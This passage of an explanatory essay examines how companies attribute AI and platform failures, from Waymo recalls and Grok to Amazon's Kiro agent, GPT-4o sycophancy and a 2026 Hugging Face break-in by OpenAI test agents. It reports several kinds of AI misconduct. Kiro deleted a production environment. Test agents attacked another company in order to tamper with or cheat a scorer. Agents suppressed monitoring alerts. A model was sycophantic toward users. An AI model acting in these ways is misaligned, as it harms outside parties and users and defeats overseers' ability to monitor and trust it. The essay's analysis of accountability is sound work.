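| 11 and 19 April | 6 | restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
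| 18 May | 7 | restricted it again, then recalled 3,871 cars and updated them all by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | stopped driverless freeway rides and recalled 4,488 cars, with a full remedy still in development |

The six cars in April, all in Phoenix, drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The three cars in November also entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

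Potter dates a three-car entry near Burlingame to 5 November, not 9 November. If this is the same event and the earlier date is right, it happened before the 6 November update and is not evidence against it. The event would still have happened more than four months after Waymo finished installing the June remedy.

"Isolated" is doubtful for another reason. The 24 entries span about 30 weeks, slightly less than one a week. If they were independent and averaged one a week, a day with seven would occur by chance about once in 13 million years. The cars share their software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next to arrive will probably misread it too.

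Entries into closed freeway lanes may still be rare. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo told CNN incidents of all kinds were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. A rate of entries per freeway mile, or better, per closure encountered, would show how rare they are. But Waymo had known since April that its cars could enter closed lanes, and by November it had tried and failed to solve the problem.

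### The case for learning after release

The developers' best reply is that no set of tests covers everything and that real use reveals what testing missed. Reid wrote that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and Microsoft wrote that improving Bing "can't be done solely in the lab". Two months later, Microsoft (2023) described the methods it had used before release to find and reduce potential harms, and said it expected to keep learning as more people used the product.

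The long-tail arithmetic supports them. In the example above, 100,000 test queries missed nine-tenths of the badly handled questions, all of which would turn up on the first day of public use. A developer that waited to find them all would never release anything, and people would go without a product that might be better than what they had.

Besides testing at random, developers can deliberately try satire, jokes and absurd questions, and Google did use such adversarial testing before launch. Developers can also limit exposure while they learn. If a product would get 100 million uses a day, releasing it to 1% of users first would make a one-in-a-million failure happen about once a day instead of 100 times. Google had tried AI Overviews on some of its search traffic, and Microsoft's chatbot was still in a limited preview when its problems appeared.

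The reply is also weaker when failures endanger people who never agreed to use the product. A road worker behind a row of cones can't ignore a car travelling at freeway speed the way a reader can ignore advice to eat rocks. The reply covers only what the developer has yet to learn, so it could excuse the first Waymo that drove past a ramp closure sign in April much more easily than the three that drove into coned-off lanes in November.

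### Signs of a real edge case

Earlier occurrences are the easiest sign for outsiders to check. It is more useful to search for the same hazard than for the exact circumstances, since the narrower search will usually find nothing. Counting database records can also understate how often a hazard has occurred. The AI Incident Database, for example, groups the 13 construction-zone entries of April and May into a single record.

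A hazard log, the developer's running list of known dangers and what it has done about each, is better evidence because it shows what the company knew before the failure. Outsiders rarely see one, but a recall chronology can reveal part of the same history. A company that records every danger its engineers can think of will seem to have foreseen more of its failures than one that records hardly any, so regulators who punish every entry would encourage companies to write less down. It is more useful to check whether the company acted on the entry. In the Waymo power cut case, for instance, a log might show whether anybody had asked how many cars could request help at once.

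Recurrence after a fix is strong evidence against calling a failure an edge case, because by then the developer has studied the problem and believes it has solved it. In June, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that problems returning after quick fixes cast doubt on how Waymo checks that its repairs work. The school bus recall raised the same doubt, though here too the fix may have helped. Waymo had 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. This small drop may understate the fix's effect, because the fleet was larger by autumn and the comparison leaves out the summer, when the repaired software may have done better. Waymo's freeway mileage in the two periods is also unknown.

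Waymo's other recall in November 2026 is a better candidate for a real edge case. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer directing traffic at a junction, then temporarily lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. Officers often direct traffic, but they may rarely be blocked from view at a critical moment. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. It could support the label by publishing how often its cars lose sight of someone directing traffic and what they did in those cases before and after the update.

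## What do developers of chatbots and AI agents blame?

Developers of chatbots and AI agents (systems that take actions for a user, such as changing files) have blamed failures on unusual situations (edge cases), outsiders, employees, users, and their own testing and monitoring. Each explanation implies an upward counterfactual, because naming a cause normally suggests that the failure wouldn't have happened without it.

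A failure usually has several such causes. If strangers goad a chatbot into insulting people, the insults result from both the goading and the chatbot's tendency to give in to it. A developer who names only the strangers may be telling the truth, but is naming the cause it can do least about. It therefore helps to ask what would have prevented the failure if the developer's statement is right, and whether anyone can check.

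### Outsiders and employees

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and the company shut it down. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay might well not have posted those messages if those users had left it alone, but anyone releasing a chatbot on Twitter should expect some users to provoke it. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised the next day. He still described a coordinated attack, but he also admitted that Microsoft had made a critical oversight in preparing for it, which made the company's own testing part of the explanation.

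Elon Musk's xAI blamed a change made inside the company. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" on X, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with users' messages. The sentence leaves out who made the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI added that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes, and it promised new checks on employees.

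By xAI's account, a working approval step would have prevented the episode. But The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. "Unauthorized" could mean that an employee bypassed a real control, or that xAI had a rule against such changes but nothing to enforce it. A log showing who could edit the prompt, and what was supposed to stop them, would show which happened. xAI did publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can look for later changes, as long as the published prompts are the ones in use.

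On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the blame on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that in some cases Grok had made Nazi references without such prompting. A few days later xAI apologised and instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI called it "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025)).

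xAI supported the second explanation with experiments. It ran what engineers call ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal changes the result. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the findings on his blog (Willison (2025)). xAI identified three passages in Grok's instructions as responsible. One told it that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

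An ablation tests an upward counterfactual. The engineers keep the model and the users' posts fixed, delete a line from the instructions, and see whether the reply improves. Anyone with access to the same model and the old instructions could repeat the test.

The ablations are good evidence that the instructions were a cause. They don't show that the failure was independent of the language model, because deleting lines from the instructions doesn't change the model. xAI could test whether the model mattered by giving the same three passages to other companies' models. If those models became rude but didn't praise Hitler, something about Grok's own training must have contributed too.

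Within days xAI described two faults in its new model, Grok 4, that did involve the model's reasoning. In one, the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said when users asked for its opinion. Willison reports that xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt. Fixing a fault by editing the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt alone caused it.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His family sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. In a court filing that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (quoted by LexisNexis from NBC News). The Verge's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI cited its terms of use, which prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without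 a parent or guardian's consent and prohibit bypassing its protections or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

The filing implies that Adam would not have come to harm in this way if he had followed the terms. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave, so in the family's view the product needed to be different.

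The words in OpenAI's list need different evidence. Whether the use was unauthorised depends on the terms of use and on whether his parents had consented. Whether it was unforeseeable depends on what OpenAI expected. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a different failure, that it tests how models answer questions about suicide before releasing them. So it had foreseen that users would raise the subject, though it may not have foreseen every way around its safeguards. The terms of use could have prevented harm only if a teenager in distress had followed them or OpenAI had enforced them.

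OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), did not use the word "misuse". In it, OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and wrote that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It had given the court the full transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. That may be a good reason for sealing them, but the public then couldn't judge whether the context changed anything. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

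OpenAI says a California court has since coordinated several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. This procedural step doesn't settle whether misuse is a valid defence or what caused Adam's death.

### Amazon, Kiro and the moral crumple zone

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at its cloud computing business, AWS. In the story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes in mid-December, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted one customer system for 13 hours.

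Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false".

Amazon left much of the story undisputed, including that Kiro was involved and had deleted the environment. It called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. The two accounts conflict most clearly over the second event, but the main dispute is over what caused the first.

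Amazon argued that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". According to Gizmodo, it also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the same error but didn't. This is a good objection, because Amazon's argument shows only that an engineer with those permissions *could* have deleted the environment. To call Kiro's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that an engineer with the same task and permissions would have been about as likely to delete it. Amazon could test this by giving the task to several engineers, and to Kiro several times, in a copy of the system that no customer uses.

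Amazon is right that the access controls mattered, since narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it. But that doesn't show the cause was "not AI", because an event can have two causes. The safeguards Amazon added included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review could catch a bad decision by a person or an agent, so adding it doesn't show whether AI was a cause either.

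Blaming the user may create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly a plane whose state they didn't understand, and they received much of the blame.

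The engineer in the Kiro case fits this description only if they had little control. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, and that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". If Kiro asked before deleting the environment and the engineer agreed, the engineer had a real chance to prevent the outage, as did Uber's safety operator in Tempe, who could have braked if she had been watching the road. The engineer had much less control if somebody had turned the requests off, or if Kiro's request didn't make clear what it was about to delete.

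It also matters who set up the role. An engineer who uses permissions that another team made too broad hasn't misconfigured anything, so "user error" would be the wrong name for the mistake.

Amazon's managers had also set an 80% weekly use goal for the tool and were closely tracking its adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon described peer review for this kind of access as an additional safeguard, which suggests the company hadn't required it before. It would be odd to place sole responsibility on an engineer who did what management encouraged, with permissions the company had granted and no second reviewer.

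It is therefore plausible but unproven that this is a moral crumple zone. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. But it has not publicly named the engineer, who may have suffered little, and we don't know what Kiro asked before it acted. Amazon could settle most of this by publishing the internal postmortem that the Financial Times mentions, with the engineer's name removed.

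### Blaming the developer's own tests

When a developer blames its own process, the claim is easier to check. The developer usually still has the model, the tests and the logs, so it can change the thing it blames and see what happens.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed its second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

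In the second explanation, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had given generally good results. So had its A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new model had to pass before launch. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

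OpenAI also tentatively explained what had gone wrong in training. Developers train chatbots partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and these ratings sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. The company thought that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

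This account contains at least three upward counterfactuals. The easiest to check is that a sycophancy test would have caught the problem. OpenAI can run such a test on the withdrawn update and the previous version, and see whether the scores differ enough to stop a launch. To find out whether the thumbs ratings made the difference, its engineers would have to repeat the training without them and change nothing else, which is expensive.

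The third is that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Cancelling the launch would have prevented the failure, but whether OpenAI should follow the same rule for future launches depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about every update, a company that always listened would never release one. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o since releasing the model in May 2024, so even a complete record of the testers' opinions would give only a rough estimate of how often their doubts are mistaken.

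OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. After each new launch, outsiders can ask whether testers objected and what the company did about it, though they can't rerun its tests on a withdrawn model.

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 gives a measure of how many requests a fault affected, which OpenAI's does not. Users of its Claude models had been complaining since August that the answers were getting worse. The company traced this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. The bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

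The misrouting became more common after a routine change on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service that also offers Claude, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September.

Anthropic was more candid in reporting its worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, than Google was in reporting one in 7 million for AI Overviews, which covered only policy violations. But the share of users affected may have been different. If the bug struck at random, somebody who sent ten requests during that hour had about an 83% chance (1 − 0.84¹⁰) of at least one going to the wrong server. If it kept sending the same people to the wrong servers, perhaps only 16% of users were affected, but nearly all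 of their requests went wrong. Random errors would mildly annoy many users, while repeated errors would convince a smaller group that Claude had become much worse.

The Vertex figure also offers a way to test the explanation, because customers there used the same models with almost no misrouting. If they had noticed the same decline at the end of August, misrouting could not have been the main reason for it. One developer commenting on the postmortem said the figure matched their experience. That is only an anecdote, and a survey of Vertex customers would be stronger evidence.

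Anthropic also denied a common suspicion, writing that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand" (Willison). Outsiders can test this by sending the same questions at busy and quiet times for several weeks and comparing the answers.

Anthropic publicly revised its account of the problem while it was still investigating. On 12 September, it added to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second issue had also affected another model. A dated addition like this one probably makes a company more believable, although Cruise's leaders had worried that editing their statement would damage their credibility.

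Anthropic acknowledged taking too long to notice the bugs, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it was changing its internal processes to prevent similar disruptions. The following spring, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the company traced the trouble to three overlapping product changes (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026)). These causes were new, so the earlier repairs may have worked, but six weeks of complaints suggests that Anthropic was still slow to detect a decline its users could see. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by its response in the meantime.

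### Four accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July and a much fuller account on 26 August, which it summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own report in August. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out the state's allegations.

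| Account | Causes | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test | Several models; no number of agents |
| OpenAI, August | Four kinds of misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards, and a weak response to early signs | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's |
| METR and Redwood, August | Agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, in order to cheat | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which 700 joined the attack |
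| California, November | Ignored warnings and inadequate monitoring | About 700 agents over two and a half days |

OpenAI's first account dealt mostly with what the models did. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had intentionally left some safeguards off for the test, but described the setting as a "highly isolated environment" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, and that OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were responsible. According to OpenAI's later timeline, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later.

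In August, OpenAI added decisions by its own staff to its explanation. An internal team had seen some of the agents' forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was, and testing resumed. OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In its technical report, it called the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop.

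The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked, which affects what might have prevented it. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. In August, OpenAI agreed that most agents already had an answer, obtained by cheating, and feared that the scorer would reject it. If so, securing the solutions better would have dealt with only part of the problem.

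Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the attack. So removing tasks that may be impossible, or rewarding agents for giving up on them, might also have prevented much of the activity. OpenAI can check this by rerunning the test with those changes in a properly sealed environment, and it is now training its models to stop safely when a task can't be done.

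OpenAI did test one upward counterfactual. It built an evaluation of how prone its models are to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it doesn't prove they would have prevented the break-in. Hundreds of agents joined within hours of one agent finding a way in, so a few agents that still tried might have been enough.

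OpenAI's claim about monitoring is weaker. It monitors some of its models with software that reads their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working, but it had not applied this to the test. It wrote that its "currently deployed" system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by August it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour, which would make this incident easier to detect. Running the early July version on the same records, and reporting how many false alarms it raised, would be more informative.

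The claim also treats people's responses and the agents' behavior under monitoring as fixed, though both might have changed. Staff had noticed earlier signs without stopping the tests. OpenAI has tried to fix this with a rule that, for the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As for the agents, California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

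The independent investigation can't settle these questions. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)) and took no payment from it. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of safeguards or the quality of the company's own investigation. Greenblatt writes that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and that checking its claims was outside their scope. Their findings are good evidence about motives and numbers during that week, but they neither support nor contradict OpenAI's claim about monitoring.

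California's lawsuit mostly concerns what the investigators left out. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI's admission about late May gives the claim of foreseeability some support, though seeing agents break rules inside a company's systems is not the same as foreseeing an attack on another company. Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Even if every lab faces the same problem, this doesn't show that OpenAI handled its own warnings well. The reply could also count against OpenAI, because a problem every lab knows about is hard to call unforeseeable.

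The most specific allegation, as Xinhua reports, is Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in over 80 test incidents, but had made only 27 of these public. In July, OpenAI had written that it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. Both statements could be true if the undisclosed incidents were minor. A list of all the incidents, with a date and a sentence on what each agent did, would show whether OpenAI left out trivial cases or serious ones.

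## How do platforms explain harm from recommender systems?

A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts or videos to show each person, and in what order. When one is linked to harm, social media companies usually blame a technical error, point out that harmful content makes up a tiny share of what people see, or argue that something else caused the harm. Each explanation depends on a comparison with a feed that nobody saw. Harm from a feed is also harder to trace than a robotaxi crash, where investigators can study a few seconds of data from one car. A teenager who develops an eating disorder after two years on Instagram may have scrolled past hundreds of thousands of items, nearly all harmless on their own, so investigators have no single moment to study.

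The software also learns from its users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube's system infers what people like from what they watch, changes what they like through its recommendations, and then updates on their new behaviour. An engineer can't delete one video from someone's history and hold the rest fixed, because the later recommendations depended partly on that video.

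### Which feed would people have seen instead?

The usual substitute is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It removes the ranking but keeps the list of followed accounts, some of which the ranking may have suggested. It also keeps posts that people wrote in a style the ranking rewards. Both can make the ranking look less influential than it was.

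A company that has just changed its ranking software may instead compare it with an earlier version. This is the right way to judge the change, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Critics often have in mind a third comparison, with not using the platform at all. The harm measured this way depends on what people would do with the time and whether their friends would leave too. For example, a girl who quits Instagram may feel left out if her classmates keep using it.

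An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a girl's current feed shows her 300 posts a day, 30 of them about dieting.

| Feed | Posts a day | About dieting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Earlier ranking | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Chronological | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| No use | 0 | 0, plus whatever she meets elsewhere | none |

The company could truthfully say that dieting posts make up no larger a share of her feed than they would in a chronological one. A critic could also truthfully say that the ranking doubles the number she sees, because it keeps her scrolling for longer. Share and number can also diverge in real feeds. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines how interventions such as Facebook's ranking changes of 2016 and 2021 affected political posts in the feed. In one case, their share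 changed greatly while their number barely changed.

### The Instagram Reels error

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world reported seeing gore in Reels, the app's feed of short videos. The next day a Meta spokesperson said the company had fixed "an error that caused some users to see content" that Instagram should not have recommended, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. The company apologised but did not explain what the error was.

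Meta didn't disclose how many people the error affected, according to BOOM's *Meta Fixes Error That Pushed Graphic Videos Into Instagram Feeds*. Some of the videos had millions of views, and users reported seeing them even with Instagram's sensitive content filter at its strictest setting, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025).

Meta's explanation implies an upward counterfactual, that without the error these users would have seen their normal feeds. This is plausible, since so many people noticed a sudden change at once. But "error" could mean that a filter stopped working, that an update made the ranking favour violent videos, or that someone changed a setting. Each would need a different repair, and no one can tell from Meta's statement whether it made the right one.

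The error also doesn't explain why the videos were on Instagram. A later CBS News investigation identified more than 600 accounts that posted real-world violence between February and April 2025, and found that gore was still easy to reach. People who ran such accounts described a grey market in which gambling sites and other banned advertisers paid them to put promotions among the videos. If so, the error exposed more people to a supply of violent videos that already existed and continued after the error ended. Some of the videos may not have broken Meta's rules, which allow some graphic videos, for example to raise awareness of human rights abuses.

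On the day of the apology, Meta also updated its *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) and reported that violent and graphic content had become more prevalent on Instagram as it adjusted its detection technology. It added that its January policy changes, under which it stopped proactively removing certain content, had so far made no "meaningful impact" on the prevalence of content that broke its rules. Neither statement shows what caused the Reels error, but Meta had recently changed both its detection technology and its policies, so it needed to say whether either change was involved.

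### How many views are 0.1%?

Prevalence is Meta's term for the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. To estimate it, the company samples content that people saw and has it labelled. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views. Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos it should have removed. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, but includes livestreams that have become ordinary videos. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced the figure to the public in 2021 and put it at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. By the last quarter of 2024, it had fallen to 0.08% to 0.09%, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

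Both are better measures than the number of posts a company removes, because they can include harmful content that nobody reported and no software detected. YouTube also argues that they are better than the time a video stays up. A video that stays up for a day and gets 100 views does less harm than one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours.

Even a small share of views can be a very large number. YouTube (2026) reports that Shorts, its short videos, average 200 billion views a day. At the rate for late 2024, 160 to 180 million of those daily views would go to videos that break YouTube's rules. This is a rough estimate because Shorts may have a different rate from the rest of YouTube. The two figures may also count views differently, since YouTube changed how it counts Shorts views in parts of its product in March 2025 but did not change how it calculates the violative view rate.

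YouTube could replace this estimate with a real figure, but when it launched the metric, it declined to give the total number of views, according to the NZ Herald, and said a percentage put the problem in context. A percentage allows comparisons between years with different amounts of viewing, but it can also make progress look greater than it was. The rate fell by about three-quarters between late 2017 and late 2020, but if total viewing had doubled in that time, the number of violative views would have fallen by only about half.

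The published rate is reassuring for an average viewer, who would see a violative video about every 12 days if they watched 100 videos a day. But recommender systems show different people different videos. If all the violative views went to one viewer in a hundred, each of those people would see eight or nine such videos a day, and the published rate would be the same. Facebook makes a comparison with air pollution, but a regulator with several monitoring stations can see that the air is worse beside a motorway, whereas a single rate for a whole platform doesn't show which users are most exposed.

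A three-month average can also hide a bad day. Suppose an error like the one in Reels meant that, on one day of a 90-day quarter, half the videos shown to 1% of users broke Meta's rules. The error would add 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 90, or less than 0.006 percentage points, to the quarterly figure. Meta publishes its figures as ranges about 0.01 points wide, so few readers would notice the increase.

More importantly, both measures count only content that breaks the company's rules. Thousands of permitted videos about dieting don't raise the rate, even if together they make someone ill. Videos that Instagram allows but shouldn't recommend wouldn't count either, so prevalence could miss part of a recommender failure no matter how many people it affected.

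### Why the share goes up or down

The published rates can change even when the content on a platform does not. YouTube recorded a slight rise in its rate in 2025 because it had tightened its rules on gambling content. A company can likewise lower its rate by loosening its rules. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrote that the measured rate of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because better training and workflows had changed how its reviewers labelled the samples, not because such content had become more common.

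Small labelling mistakes have a large effect at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless video in 2,000 as violative, they add 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate, more than half of YouTube's rate for late 2024. YouTube publishes a 95% confidence interval but acknowledges that the interval doesn't account for the quality of its reviewers' decisions. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and the true rate could lie well outside it.

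Meta's explanations for changes in violent and graphic content on Facebook deserve a closer look.

| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to its detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "real world events" |

Meta attributed the fall to its own technology and the larger rise to outside events. Both explanations may be true, and Meta doesn't always blame outside events for a rise, since it had linked the 2024 rise on Instagram to its own adjustments. But it had also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The rise appeared in the next report, so some of it may come from the new method. Meta could check this by measuring the same sample with both methods.

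Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes the rise in the share of views that were of violating content as 0.05% on both Facebook and Instagram, meaning 0.05 percentage points. On Instagram, the share rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%, an increase of about half, or roughly 500,000 more violating views per billion.

### Switching the ranking off

The best-known attempt to measure what happens without the platforms' ranking algorithms took place during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

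In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, to limit misinformation, while Guess and colleagues were running their experiment. The users who kept the ranked feed therefore saw a version meant to limit misinformation more than usual. Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that their paper had already warned that results might differ in another period.

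The criticism applies most strongly to the finding that the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, because the emergency ranking was suppressing such content in the comparison group. It applies less to the finding about attitudes, though an ordinary ranking might have affected attitudes when the emergency one did not. The period studied can change the result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed and finds that engagement falls on average but rises in about a third of the months.

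A more basic problem is that taking the ranking away from people who have used it for years doesn't show how it has already affected them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking experienced users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would remain nearly as fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided part of this problem by turning the ranking on for some users as well as off for others. In the summer of 2023, about a quarter of the X users they recruited were using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked feed. Without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people finished.

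| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9, not significant |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0, not significant |
| Negative about Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2, not significant |

The last row helps explain the difference between the columns. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after the ranking was removed. The chronological feed then showed them those accounts' posts, so part of the ranking's influence remained.

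The part of the experiment in the right-hand column had about three times as many people as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect there. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves. The minority who preferred a chronological feed may have been easier to influence than everyone else, which would also produce a difference between the columns. Neither switch significantly affected people's party allegiance or their hostility to the other side.

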